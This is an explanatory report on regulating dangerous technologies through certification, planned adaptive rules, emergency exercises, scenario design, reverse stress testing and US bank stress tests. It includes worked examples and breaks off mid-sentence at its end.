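# Scenario exercises, stress tests and continuing preparedness in the regulation of advanced technologies

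## One-off approval and continuing preparation

Regulators of dangerous technologies have two broad methods. Under one-off certification, a regulator approves a product or firm once, before use, on evidence that it meets set requirements. Under continuing preparedness, firms and public authorities keep testing after approval. They work through an imagined emergency, record what went wrong, fix it and test again. Airports, banks, nuclear plants, hospitals and disaster agencies all do some of this, and governments and researchers have begun to try it for threats from artificial intelligence. Most regimes combine the two methods, and people usually disagree about how much to rely on each.

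In this report, a scenario is a described course of events used to test a response, whether or not anyone expects it to happen. A stress test uses calculation or simulation to check whether a firm, plant, system or authority would withstand a severe scenario.

### The assumptions behind a certificate

One-off certification starts with requirements, such as the load a wing must bear or the clinical trials a drug must pass. The applicant produces evidence, and the regulator compares it with the requirements and grants or refuses approval. The matter is then closed unless something reopens it.

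One-off approval gives the applicant a strong reason to cooperate, because it cannot sell or operate without the certificate, and lets the regulator stop a bad design before anyone depends on it. But the certificate stays sound only if the product has not changed since the test, the regulator knew the ways it could fail, and people use it in conditions like those of the test. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), a survey of how US agencies update old rules, describes cases that show how each of these assumptions can prove wrong.

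A standard can become outdated when the thing it covers changes. US states, for example, apply minimum nutrient rules to animal feed, relying on reports from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Breeders keep changing the animals, so a feed standard that suits the chickens of one decade can be inadequate for their descendants. The problem is greater for software, which a developer can alter every week.

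In 1974 cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft. Federal accident investigators had already recommended a remedy, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted it. The case is an imperfect example of ignorance, because the problem was known but the certification was not updated in time.

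With medicines, the conditions of use change after approval. A clinical trial follows a fairly small and uniform group of fairly healthy adults. Once the drug is on sale, doctors prescribe it to a far larger and more varied group of people, sometimes for unapproved ("off-label") purposes. The US drug regulator collected reports of side effects after approval, but McCray and colleagues point out that this relied on busy doctors suspecting a drug they had prescribed and taking the time to report it. Pressure for reform came after headlines about serious side effects of the painkiller Vioxx, which was already on the market.

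### Risk, uncertainty and the Collingridge dilemma

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the regulator can know in advance. Where people can estimate probabilities, they face risk. *Risk governance and risk based regulation* (2019) collects several definitions of risk, and one standard definition is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. If a failure would cost $1 billion and engineers put its chance at 1 in 1,000 per year, the risk is $1 million a year, which a regulator can compare with the cost of preventing the failure.

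Uncertainty means that nobody can estimate the probability with any confidence. If experts can say only that it is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives anything from $10 million a year down to $10,000, a range too wide to settle the comparison. If they can't give even a range, the calculation can't be done. Ranges this wide are not unusual. McCray and colleagues write that, for hazards that cause chronic disease, estimates of the benefit from reducing exposure can span orders of magnitude.

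The risk of rare disasters in complicated systems is especially uncertain. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, gives two reasons: the systems are too complex to model fully, and severe failures are so infrequent that most people who work with them, and even most institutions, never experience one. Long experience with a stable design reduces the uncertainty, but a major design change increases it again.

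Certification works best for risks whose probabilities can be estimated. A test of response has an advantage under uncertainty because it doesn't require a probability. A hospital can find out whether it would cope with a week without mains power even if it has no idea how likely such an outage is. Someone still has to choose which emergencies to test, and that choice involves some judgement of likelihood.

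Regulation also has a timing problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology who described it in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, society could still steer it easily but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in his book (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms, workers and customers have adapted to the technology and will defend it.

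*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the Collingridge dilemma as a real but not disabling problem for regulation. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new industrial process, for example, may emit a pollutant whose effects chemists have understood for decades. Much less was known about the risks of civil aviation and nuclear power when they began, but the article counts both as successes. It credits layers of backup protection and the small number of technically competent organisations that run the facilities. It expects more trouble where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and hard to define, which fairly describes general-purpose AI.

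Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. For a regulator, the dilemma is a reason to use both one-off approval and repeated testing, because a technology is easiest to control at approval but better understood later, when testing continues. A regulator that relies on approval alone uses most of its leverage when it knows least about the technology.

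### Rules with a review date

Regulators who know little when they make a rule can schedule its correction at the same time. This is called planned adaptive regulation, or planned adaptation. McCray and colleagues reserve the term for programmes that both commit in advance to re-evaluating an existing policy from scratch and systematically gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

The survey looked at 32 US initiatives that officials or lawyers had described as reviews of existing rules, and only five met this standard. Those five programmes covered air pollution, transport safety, medicines, and human and animal nutrition. More than half of the 32 failed a basic check that the review had taken place and had dealt with matters of substance, including six promises of regular review cycles that the researchers could not confirm anyone had carried out. In the remaining cases, agencies either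 changed rules without learning anything new or learned something but left their rules unchanged. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of its past rules but, as far as its own staff knew, never adjusted a rule in response.

The air pollution programme is the most developed. The law requires a fresh scientific review of each national air quality standard every five years. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency summarise the research, and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider a new standard. The agency has missed this schedule, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued, but the reviews have still led to changes in the standards. The early particle rules covered all particles suspended in the air. After studies showed that smaller particles were most strongly associated with illness, the agency moved its limits first to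 particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5.

Agencies have good reasons to dislike planned adaptation. It is hard to enforce a rule that everyone expects to change, revisions can look like weakness, and money for rewriting old rules comes out of the budget for new ones. But McCray and colleagues argue that if a decision is permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research into whether it was right. They also found that the pressure for planned adaptation had come from outside the agencies, often from Congress, and that all five programmes kept the people who reassess the evidence separate from those who rewrite the rule. The International Risk Governance Council has since looked for wider uses, and its *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that covered natural hazards, self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

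### The cycle, and what it can test

Planned adaptation keeps the rule up to date. Whether anyone could carry out the rule on a bad night is a separate matter, and finding out is the business of continuing preparedness. The fullest official description of the cycle is FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the doctrine that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency offers to anyone who runs exercises. Reduced to its working parts, and with some detail from the FAA's *Airport Emergency Plan* (2010), a guidance document for airports, it goes like this:

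1. Senior officials set priorities for several years ahead, drawing on hazard assessments and on faults that earlier exercises and real incidents exposed. Planners turn the priorities into objectives that an observer can measure. The FAA's example is to notify every response agency within two minutes.
2. Planners write a scenario to suit the objectives. For the larger exercises they add a timed list of events, which controllers feed in to force decisions.
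3. Participants respond. Evaluators watch and compare what they see with the written plan.
4. Participants talk the exercise over immediately afterwards. The evaluators look for root causes and write an after-action report, the record of what the exercise showed and what needs correcting.
5. The organisation makes the corrections, and managers track each one until it is finished. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) wants corrective actions to be specific and measurable, with a time limit.
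6. A new exercise tests the corrections, and its results go into the next set of priorities.

In *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), the law professor Rory Van Loo shows that stress testing has spread from engineered products, such as bridges and aircraft wings, to firms and public authorities. The best-known tests of firms are those of banks, which regulators require to model whether they could survive a recession. Other tests cover much of a sector. As a condition of federal funding, US hospital groups and public health agencies must take part in an annual "surge test" in which they find places for evacuated patients. Public authorities can also test themselves, as the US health department did in 2019 when it had officials role-play their response to a pandemic.

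When an authority is tested, the organisation that designs the exercise may also be the one that a bad result would embarrass. Van Loo argues that agencies left to themselves often design tests that hide their failures, and proposes that outsiders help design, run and judge the tests.

Exercises also differ in how much of the real response they involve. FEMA and the FAA agree closely on the three main types.

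| Type | What participants do | What stays imaginary |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss, with a facilitator, what they would do as a scenario unfolds | Everything except the conversation |
| Functional exercise | Perform their real coordinating tasks, in real time and under pressure, as controllers feed in events | The movement of crews and equipment |
| Full-scale exercise | Send real people and equipment to a site and work the emergency there | The emergency itself, and its victims |

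A tabletop exercise costs little and can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to call the hospitals, but it does not test whether the radios work. In its guidance, the FAA tells airports to complete a simpler type of exercise before a more demanding one, while FEMA's doctrine recommends increasing complexity without requiring a fixed order. According to the National Academies, Denver's airport builds up through discussions, tabletop exercises and functional exercises to a full-scale exercise every three years.

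### Why people need to rehearse

The case for this expense is partly psychological. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine or recall one like it, a habit psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. Disasters that nobody involved has lived through are hard to imagine or recall, so people neglect them. Van Loo notes that people spend on precautions after a catastrophe, but the memory fades and the neglect can return.

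Near misses often make people less wary of a danger. On several space shuttle launches, NASA staff saw insulating foam break away from the external fuel tank, and on one occasion it damaged a wing. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and staff took this as evidence that the foam was less dangerous than they had thought. Psychologists call this error outcome bias. In 2003 foam punctured a wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Research that Van Loo cites finds that people in other settings also tend to lower their estimate of a danger after a close call with no consequences.

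A simulated crisis is meant to let people feel the consequences that a near miss spares them. This seems plausible to me only if the simulation is allowed to go badly. An exercise that everyone comes through comfortably could leave officials overconfident, much as a safe shuttle landing can after a near miss.

Van Loo compares ordinary risk analysis to a blood test and a stress test to a treadmill test. A doctor can learn a good deal about a patient's heart from a blood test, but a treadmill test shows how the body copes as the speed rises. Similarly, forecasts and risk models describe a threat but not how an organisation would respond to it, whereas a simulation shows how its leaders make decisions and solve problems. A poor result should lead to treatment for the patient or corrective action in the organisation.

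The comparison is useful, but it somewhat overstates what some of these exercises test. A bank's stress test is largely a calculation, which makes it more like the blood sample, and participants in a tabletop exercise describe what they would do without doing it. Van Loo concedes that the distinctions between these tools are not sharp.

Van Loo acknowledges that the evidence for exercises is weaker for whole organisations than for individuals. For individuals, the article cites a review of 26 experiments on flight simulators and a study in which student nurses tested better after simulated emergencies. Disasters are too few and too different from one another to give good statistics on organisations, and no one can observe what would have happened without the exercise. The article calls its recommendations "working hypotheses".

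### Both methods at one airport

Airport regulation in the United States combines approval with repeated testing. Under *14 CFR Part 139*, the FAA issues Airport Operating Certificates in four classes, of which Class I covers airports with scheduled flights by large airliners. Part 139's section *Airport emergency plan* requires each certificate holder to keep a plan with instructions for nine kinds of emergency, including fuel fires, bomb incidents, hijackings and a failure of the runway lighting. At least once every 12 months, the airport must review the plan with everyone who has a part in it, including the police and the airport's main tenants. A Class I airport must also hold a full-scale exercise at least once every 36 months.

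These exercises are elaborate. EMS World's *FAA mandate tests multi-agency response to airport emergencies* (2016) describes one in April 2016, when Richmond's airport in Virginia rehearsed the arrival of an aircraft that had lost an engine to a flock of birds. Airports usually keep operating during an exercise, so the FAA's guidance warns organisers to keep visiting ambulances out of the way of real aircraft. It also recommends a code word for real injuries, because volunteers playing victims may fall off stretchers and others may think they are acting.

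The arrangement partly addresses each weakness of a certificate. The yearly review catches changes at the airport, and the exercise held every three years can expose faults that the requirements don't cover. But under the FAA's guidance, the exercise only has to simulate an aircraft accident. Van Loo describes it as covering bombs, fires, natural disasters and hijackings, but those are emergencies that the airport's plan must address. An airport can therefore meet the requirement for decades without a full-scale rehearsal of the other eight kinds of emergency in its plan.

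The law is also weaker on correcting problems than on testing for them. The section that requires the exercise sets no pass mark and does not require airports to hold a debriefing or correct what the exercise reveals. The FAA, in its guidance, calls for a critique, a written evaluation, revised plans, retraining and further drills. Canada puts part of this into regulation. Under the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2022), an airport operator must hold a debriefing after each exercise, with all the organisations in the plan, to judge how well the plan worked and identify its deficiencies.

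## How regulators choose the scenarios

As the airport exercises show, the choice of scenario limits what a test can find, so whoever runs the test needs a good way to choose. Much of the formal work on choosing scenarios comes from banking, where disaster can be conveniently measured by the amount of money lost.

### Severe but plausible

The usual standard is that a scenario should be "severe but plausible". It is severe if it would put the firm or system under serious strain, and plausible if it is too likely to ignore. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, also wants scenarios to help banks identify ways to reduce their risk. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) defines all three requirements precisely enough to calculate with.

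The two requirements of the "severe but plausible" standard conflict because worse events are usually rarer, often much rarer. Suppose a bank's yearly loss follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. It will exceed its average by more than two standard deviations about once in 44 years, by more than three once in 740 years, and by more than four once in 32,000 years. Bankers can dismiss the once-in-32,000-years loss as fantasy, while the once-in-44-years loss may be too mild to reveal anything. The standard doesn't specify how severe a scenario should be between these two extremes.

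A deep recession also seems less plausible after a long calm, even if debts have been building up. The US Federal Reserve's *2020 Supervisory Scenarios for Annual Stress Tests Required under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2020) describes a framework that counters this tendency by calling for a sharper downturn when current conditions are stronger. Economists at the European Central Bank likewise judge severity against the state of the financial system at the time. By their measures, the scenarios in EU-wide bank tests grew more severe until 2023 and then levelled off.

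### Where scenarios come from

Past crises are the most obvious source of scenarios. Nobody can call a repeat impossible, and the records show which prices fell together and how fast. But the records cover a short period and leave out events that have not happened yet. Nuclear regulators have the same problem with floods and earthquakes larger than a plant was designed to withstand.

Experts can imagine events that have no historical precedent, but they may share the same blind spots, and a committee can soften a frightening scenario into a comfortable one. Regulators often combine expert judgement with the historical record. The Federal Reserve, for example, adds a sudden market shock to its recession scenario. It may base that shock on one historical episode, several, an invented event or a combination, and it accepts that an invented event can move prices in ways nobody has seen before.

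When the danger is a deliberate attack, intelligence about adversaries matters more than the frequency of past attacks. Attackers, unlike storms, look for the weakest point and switch methods once defenders have dealt with the old one, so these scenarios go out of date quickly.

A computer model can generate thousands of combinations of variables, including some that no committee would have proposed, but it can combine only the variables its builders included. *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024) proposes assessing banks against many plausible economic scenarios instead of a single official one.

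Firms are the remaining source of scenarios. A bank's staff know its weak points better than any regulator does, but have strong reasons not to disclose them. A regulator can partly get around this by specifying the size of a loss and requiring the bank to explain what could cause it.

### Working backwards from failure

A reverse stress test starts from failure and looks for the most plausible events that would cause it. The ECB (2025) announced one for 110 banks, to take place in 2026. Each bank had to find its own geopolitical scenario that would cut its common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio by at least three percentage points. The CET1 ratio is shareholders' equity as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. In the 2025 EU-wide test, by contrast, all the banks had faced the same scenario and lost different amounts of capital.

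The ECB (2026) published the results in July and concluded that banks could tailor scenarios to their own risks but that some of their testing methods were weak. The banks also had to name non-financial disruptions that might accompany their scenarios. Of the 110 banks, 86 considered cyberattacks relevant and 57 ranked them as the main disruption, according to ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association.

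Fixing the loss stops a bank from choosing a mild scenario, but the bank can still make failure look unlikely by choosing a far-fetched one. Supervisors want to know the most likely route to failure. Banks can look for it by writing narratives or by searching a model, and *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes methods ranging from one to the other.

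The mathematical version is short. Let s be a scenario, meaning a list of shocks, and L(s) the loss it would cause. Let K be the loss at which the bank fails, and f(s) the probability density, which measures how likely shocks close to s are. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) uses this definition, which it takes from Paul Glasserman and colleagues:

**choose the s that maximises f(s), subject to L(s) ≥ K**

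Suppose a bank is exposed to two shocks, such as a fall in house prices (a) and a rise in interest rates (b). The shocks are independent and normally distributed, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The bank's loss is 3a + 4b, and the bank fails when the loss reaches 10.

1. The density at any point (a, b) is proportional to exp(−(a² + b²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the centre (0, 0), so the most plausible failure is the nearest one.
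2. The bank fails at every point on or beyond the line 3a + 4b = 10.
3. The shortest path from the centre to that line meets it at a right angle, which means travelling in the direction (3, 4). So a = 3t and b = 4t for some number t.
4. Putting these into the equation of the line gives 9t + 16t = 10, so t = 0.4. The nearest failure point is (1.2, 1.6).
5. Its distance from the centre is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2 standard deviations.

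For the bank to fail from one shock alone, b would have to reach 2.5 or a would have to reach 3.33. The density at (1.2, 1.6) is about three times the density at (0, 2.5) and 35 times the density at (3.33, 0). If a regulator tested each shock separately at two standard deviations, the losses would be 6 and 8, and the bank would pass both tests, although the combination (1.2, 1.6) is exactly as plausible as either shock and would make the bank fail.

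Breuer and colleagues instead fix a region of plausible scenarios and search it for the largest loss. If the region is a circle of radius 2, the largest loss is 10, again at (1.2, 1.6).

They also deal with scenarios that specify only some of the shocks. The most plausible choice is to set each of the others to its expected value, given the shocks already specified. If the shocks are independent, that value is zero. But if a and b have a correlation of 0.5 and b is 2, the expected value of a is 1, so the loss is 11 and the bank fails. A regulator who assumed that a would stay at zero would calculate a loss of 8 and pass the bank.

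### When the assumed distribution is wrong

All of this depends on f, which analysts usually have to estimate from years that contain few disasters. The table shows the same example under three assumptions about f. The last is Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which makes extreme events much more common. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) uses it alongside the normal distribution to show how the choice of distribution affects plausibility. In the table, the joint distribution keeps its circular shape, and a and b are measured in units of scale because this distribution has no finite standard deviation.

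| Assumed distribution of the two shocks | Most plausible failure (a, b) | Chance that the loss reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.3% |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | (1.35, 1.49) | 5.0% |
| Student's t, two degrees of freedom | (1.2, 1.6) | 9.2% |

The scenario is the same under the t distribution as under the bell curve, but it is four times as likely. A bank that wrongly assumed the bell curve would identify the right danger but might ignore it as too rare.

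Sometimes the error changes the scenario as well. Suppose the shocks follow the same t distribution but are truly independent, and the bank fails only at a loss of 30. The density now has two peaks along the failure line. At one, near (0.2, 7.4), b causes almost all the loss, and at the other, near (9.6, 0.3), a does. An analyst who reported only the higher peak would miss a very different way for the bank to fail. *Modality for Scenario Analysis and Maximum Likelihood Allocation* (2020) warns that one scenario may not be enough when there are several peaks.

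*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) points out that a model can match the past behaviour of each risk and the correlations between them, yet still produce severe scenarios that misrepresent how a crisis happens. For example, house prices in two regions might move fairly independently for twenty years and then fall together when lenders fail.

One response is to make fewer statistical assumptions. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) builds a full market scenario from a shock to one type of asset. It starts with the normal distribution and relaxes the assumptions in stages, until it draws directly on historical observations. This removes the error of a badly chosen distribution, but it still can't produce a kind of event that is missing from the historical data.

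### Many futures instead of one worst case

For some problems, nobody can defend any choice of f. Analysts can then postpone the question of likelihood by using robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They first use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of futures. They mark the futures in which the policy misses its goals and use statistical methods to find what those futures have in common. Then they revise the policy and test it again.

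A hospital might plan to keep three days of generator fuel. Analysts would vary the length of the power cut, the state of the roads, the temperature and the number of patients. They might find that long power cuts do little harm while fuel lorries can get through, and that nearly all the failures occur when a cut lasts more than three days and the roads are blocked. The hospital could then store more fuel on site or arrange to move patients early. No one has to judge likelihood until this point, and then only to decide whether long power cuts with blocked roads are likely enough to justify the cost.

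If the hospital had planned for a single worst case, it might have picked a two-week power cut and bought two weeks of fuel. That would be expensive, and useless in a flood if the generator stood in the basement. A plan for the worst case may not work well in milder cases, because they can do damage in other ways. Like every model-based method, though, robust decision making is limited by what its model includes. If the model has no variable for flooding, the hospital won't discover the problem with the basement, however many times it runs the model.

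Where no usable model exists, people can write the scenario in prose. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it works, and keep asking what happens next. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group noticed that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist, so it went back and added to the story an urgent programme to build it.

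The group thinks the method's biggest risk may be anchoring too much on one story. Writing a scenario in detail makes it easier to imagine and so seem more likely. The group therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

### The scenarios of February 2020

The Federal Reserve published two economic scenarios for its annual bank stress tests in early February 2020, weeks before the coronavirus pandemic shut down much of the US economy. The baseline scenario was a moderate expansion. The "severely adverse" scenario was a global recession with heavy stress in corporate debt and commercial property, in which share prices fell by 50% and house prices by 28%. Neither scenario included a pandemic, although the US health department had rehearsed one the year before.

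In the adverse scenario, unemployment rose by 6.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Comparing the 6.5-point rise, rather than the 10% peak, with the real peak would make the scenario look much milder than it was. The scenario used quarterly averages, and the real quarterly average peaked at about 13%, according to a chart the Federal Reserve published in September 2020. The monthly rate, which is not quite comparable, was 14.7% in April, according to the Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020).

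The scenario's peak unemployment rate was about three percentage points too low, and its rise in unemployment was far too slow. It put unemployment at 6.1% in the second quarter of 2020, less than half the actual rate, and did not reach its peak until the third quarter of 2021.

Figures for economic output are also easy to misread, because some are annualised and others are not. The February adverse scenario had gross domestic product (GDP) falling by 8.5% from peak to trough. In April the Fed wrote a new scenario in which GDP shrank by 31.5% in one quarter "at an annualized rate", meaning the fall that would result if the economy kept shrinking at that pace for a year. The fall within the quarter is only about 9%. The February figure comparable to 31.5% is 9.9%, the annualised fall in that scenario's worst quarter.

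The new scenario was one of three that the Fed wrote to see how banks might fare in the pandemic. In the V-shaped scenario the economy recovered quickly, in the U-shaped one it recovered slowly, and in the W-shaped one a second outbreak caused a second slump. The 33 banks started with a combined CET1 ratio of 12%.

| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Fall in GDP, peak to trough | Share of loans lost over nine quarters | Lowest combined CET1 ratio |
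|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020, severely adverse | 10.0% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| V-shaped | 19.5% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 9.5% |
| U-shaped | 15.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| W-shaped | 16.0% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 7.7% |

The V-shaped scenario has by far the highest unemployment of the four, but it harms the banks only slightly more than the February scenario does. The length of the slump mattered more than its depth, so ranking the scenarios by peak unemployment would put them in the wrong order of severity.

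A scenario that gets the cause of a crisis wrong can still partly test whether banks have enough capital. A bank loses money when its borrowers stop paying, whether a virus or a debt crisis put them out of work, and capital absorbs the loss either way. The similarity of the February and V-shaped results in the table is weak evidence for this, because the Fed gave both scenarios the same falls in share and house prices, and a tax change that Congress made after the pandemic began improved the V-shaped result. Both results also come from the Fed's models, so they show how the two scenarios compare there, not how banks fared in the real recession.

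The cause of the downturn affected who would suffer and how soon. The pandemic emptied hotels and shops, but the February scenario could not represent a collapse in demand confined to a few industries, so the Federal Reserve manually lowered the credit ratings of borrowers in those industries. It also added 12% to each bank's corporate lending, because companies had rushed to draw on credit lines in March and the standard test assumes that a bank's assets stay constant. Unemployment was so high that it fell outside the range of the data behind many banks' models, and those banks relied on judgement instead.

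What an emergency response exercise tests depends on the cause of the emergency. An earthquake and a pandemic can both fill a hospital, but a pandemic also keeps nurses at home sick and affects the neighbouring hospitals that would otherwise take patients. A hospital that had rehearsed only for earthquakes would have tested whether it had enough beds, but learned little about whether it would have enough staff in a pandemic.

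The replacement scenarios had their own critics. *Stress tests lack COVID-scale stress* (2020), a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, argued that by the end of June the V-shaped scenario was very optimistic and the U-shaped one was the most likely outcome. On that view, the Fed was testing banks against something close to a forecast, when conditions could plausibly get worse than in any of the three scenarios. The Fed had already partly answered this criticism in its report, which noted that markets had improved since April and that its figures left out most of the effect of government support for households and businesses.

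### Published and secret scenarios

Money and Banking could make that objection only because the Fed had published its scenarios. But the Fed did not publish each bank's results in the three pandemic scenarios. In the W-shaped one, a quarter of the banks fell to a CET1 ratio of 4.8% or lower, close to or below the basic legal minimum of 4.5%. Readers could not tell which banks these were, and the blog complained that this cast suspicion on many banks.

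The case against publishing a scenario before the test is that firms can prepare for that scenario alone. A bank could improve its result without becoming safer by selling the assets that would do worst in the scenario and buying others that are just as risky but would hold their value in it.

The Fed's timetable gives some protection, because banks see the scenarios too late to change the positions being tested. In the 2020 test, the Fed applied the market shock to the trading positions that banks had held on 18 October 2019, and the recession to their balance sheets at the end of December. Banks read the scenarios in February. But secrecy achieves little if a regulator uses much the same scenario every year, and a bank could have guessed the 2020 scenario from the previous one. The 2019 edition of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Scenarios* also describes a severe global recession with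 stress in commercial property and corporate debt, and with unemployment peaking at 10%.

Preparing for a known scenario can serve the regulator's purpose. A bank that responds by raising more capital is better protected against losses from any cause. Staff who are learning an evacuation procedure should know in advance what they will practise. Surprise is more useful when the exercise is meant to measure how people cope without a script, or when the easiest preparation would help only against that particular scenario.

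Secrecy makes the scenario harder to challenge. No outsider would know whether the regulator had chosen an easy one. A firm that failed could not show that the events were absurd or that a competitor had faced something milder. Van Loo counts poor transparency, weak oversight and a lack of imagination among the main faults of existing stress tests.

A regulator can get some of the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by publishing its method and the range of possible scenarios beforehand, but withholding the specific scenario until after the test. Outside reviewers could see it earlier in confidence. US banks and the Fed have also disputed how much the Fed should reveal about the models it uses to estimate losses under a scenario, and this approach would not settle that dispute. Reverse stress tests largely avoid the problem. In the ECB's test, banks had to find a scenario that would produce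 a given loss, so the ECB could announce the loss months ahead.

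## Calculated stress tests of banks

In a bank stress test, the regulator chooses a hypothetical recession, estimates how much money each bank would lose as unemployment rises and house prices fall, and decides what a bank left with a thin margin of capital must do. US regulators have published results for individual banks since 2009, so banking offers more evidence than most fields on whether repeated testing works.

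### What bank capital is

A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called capital. Capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, not cash kept in reserve, and it shrinks when borrowers default. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $92.8 billion of debts has $7.2 billion of capital, so it can lose that much before it owes more than it owns.

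Regulators weight assets by risk before comparing them with capital. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the main US weights as 0% for Treasury securities, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. Suppose the bank owns $20 billion of Treasuries, $40 billion of mortgages and $40 billion of corporate loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = $60 billion, and its CET1 ratio is 7.2 ÷ 60, or 12.0%.

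A weight of zero means that the government is expected to repay the bond. The bank may still lose money if it sells the bond early, because bond prices fall when interest rates rise. Losses of this kind contributed to a bank failure in 2023.

### From a recession to a ratio

The Fed makes the official projections with its own models. Banks supply detailed data on their loans, securities and trading positions, and the models project each bank's capital, quarter by quarter, for a little over two years. For the bank above, a simplified version with no taxes might run as follows:

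1. The scenario sets the path of unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables.
2. The models estimate how many borrowers default and how much the bank recovers from them. By the worst quarter, the bank has lost $3.6 billion.
3. Over the same period, the bank earns $2.04 billion from interest and fees, after expenses.
4. Its capital falls to 7.2 − 3.6 + 2.04 = $5.64 billion. If risk-weighted assets stay at $60 billion, the ratio is 9.4%.

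The Fed uses the lowest capital ratio in the period, because a bank that runs out of capital halfway through a recession can't wait for the recovery. In the 2026 test, which assumed a severe global recession, the banks' combined ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% and then rose to 12.7%. The first and last figures differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so comparing them alone would hide most of the recession's effect on the banks' capital.

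The third step gets less attention than the losses, but it can greatly affect the result. A bank's capital can fall by less than it did in the previous test, even though its losses are larger, if its projected income has grown by more than its losses.

### The test of 2009

The first US test took place in early 2009, during a crisis in which investors did not know which large banks were solvent. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury then and is now a Fed governor, recalls the test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) as an improvised attempt to restore confidence, made "in the heat of battle".

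The Fed's Supervisory Capital Assessment Program covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The banks estimated their own losses for 2009 and 2010 under the same two scenarios, and supervisors checked and adjusted the figures. On 7 May 2009 the Fed published the results for each bank. In the harsher scenario, the 19 companies together would lose about $600 billion over the two years.

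Ten banks needed more capital. The shortfall was $185 billion measured from the end of 2008, but asset sales, share conversions and earnings in early 2009 had already reduced it to about $75 billion, of which Bank of America accounted for $34 billion. The banks had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury promised to invest in any that could not find it elsewhere. All but GMAC, a car-finance company that the government had already rescued once, managed without new public money.

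The harsher scenario assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, which was not especially harsh, since the actual average was 9.3%. The test's credibility probably came less from the scenario's severity than from the high loss estimates, the detail the Fed published and the Treasury's promise of capital. Without that promise, announcing in the middle of a panic that a bank was short of capital could have started a run on it.

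European supervisors ran a similar test in July 2010, but without a common fund to cover any shortfalls. They found only seven of 91 banks short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of losses at its banks. A regulator with no money to cover a shortfall has a reason not to look for one, although the test also had technical faults, such as its lenient treatment of government bonds.

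### How the result becomes a requirement

After the crisis, Congress made the US tests annual. For most of the 2010s the Fed could also reject a bank's plan for paying dividends and buying back shares. In 2014 it rejected five plans out of 30. Zions had too little capital in the scenario. The other four banks, including Citigroup, had enough, but the Fed judged that they had planned badly.

In 2020 the Fed replaced the verdict on projected capital with a requirement that differs from bank to bank. Each must hold a stress capital buffer on top of the 4.5% minimum. The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, a proposal of April 2025, sets out the original formula:

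**buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is larger**

Dividends count as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If the bank in the example plans to pay $0.36 billion, or 0.6%, its buffer is 12.0 − 9.4 + 0.6 = 3.2%. Its full requirement is 4.5 + 3.2 = 7.7%. A bank that entered the scenario with exactly 7.7% could lose 2.6 percentage points, pay its dividends and still have the 4.5% minimum.

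The 7.7% requirement applies to the bank's actual ratio today, 12.0%. In the scenario, the bank only has to stay above 4.5%. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists buffers of 3.2% and requirements of 7.7% for two real regional banks, Fifth Third and KeyCorp. The largest banks also face a surcharge, because their failure would do more damage. JPMorgan Chase has the smallest possible buffer, 2.5%, but a surcharge of 4.5% brings its requirement to 11.5%.

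A bank that falls below its requirement can stay open, but it faces limits on shareholder payouts and executives' bonuses, as the American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* notes. The limits tighten as the buffer runs down. For the example bank they would be:

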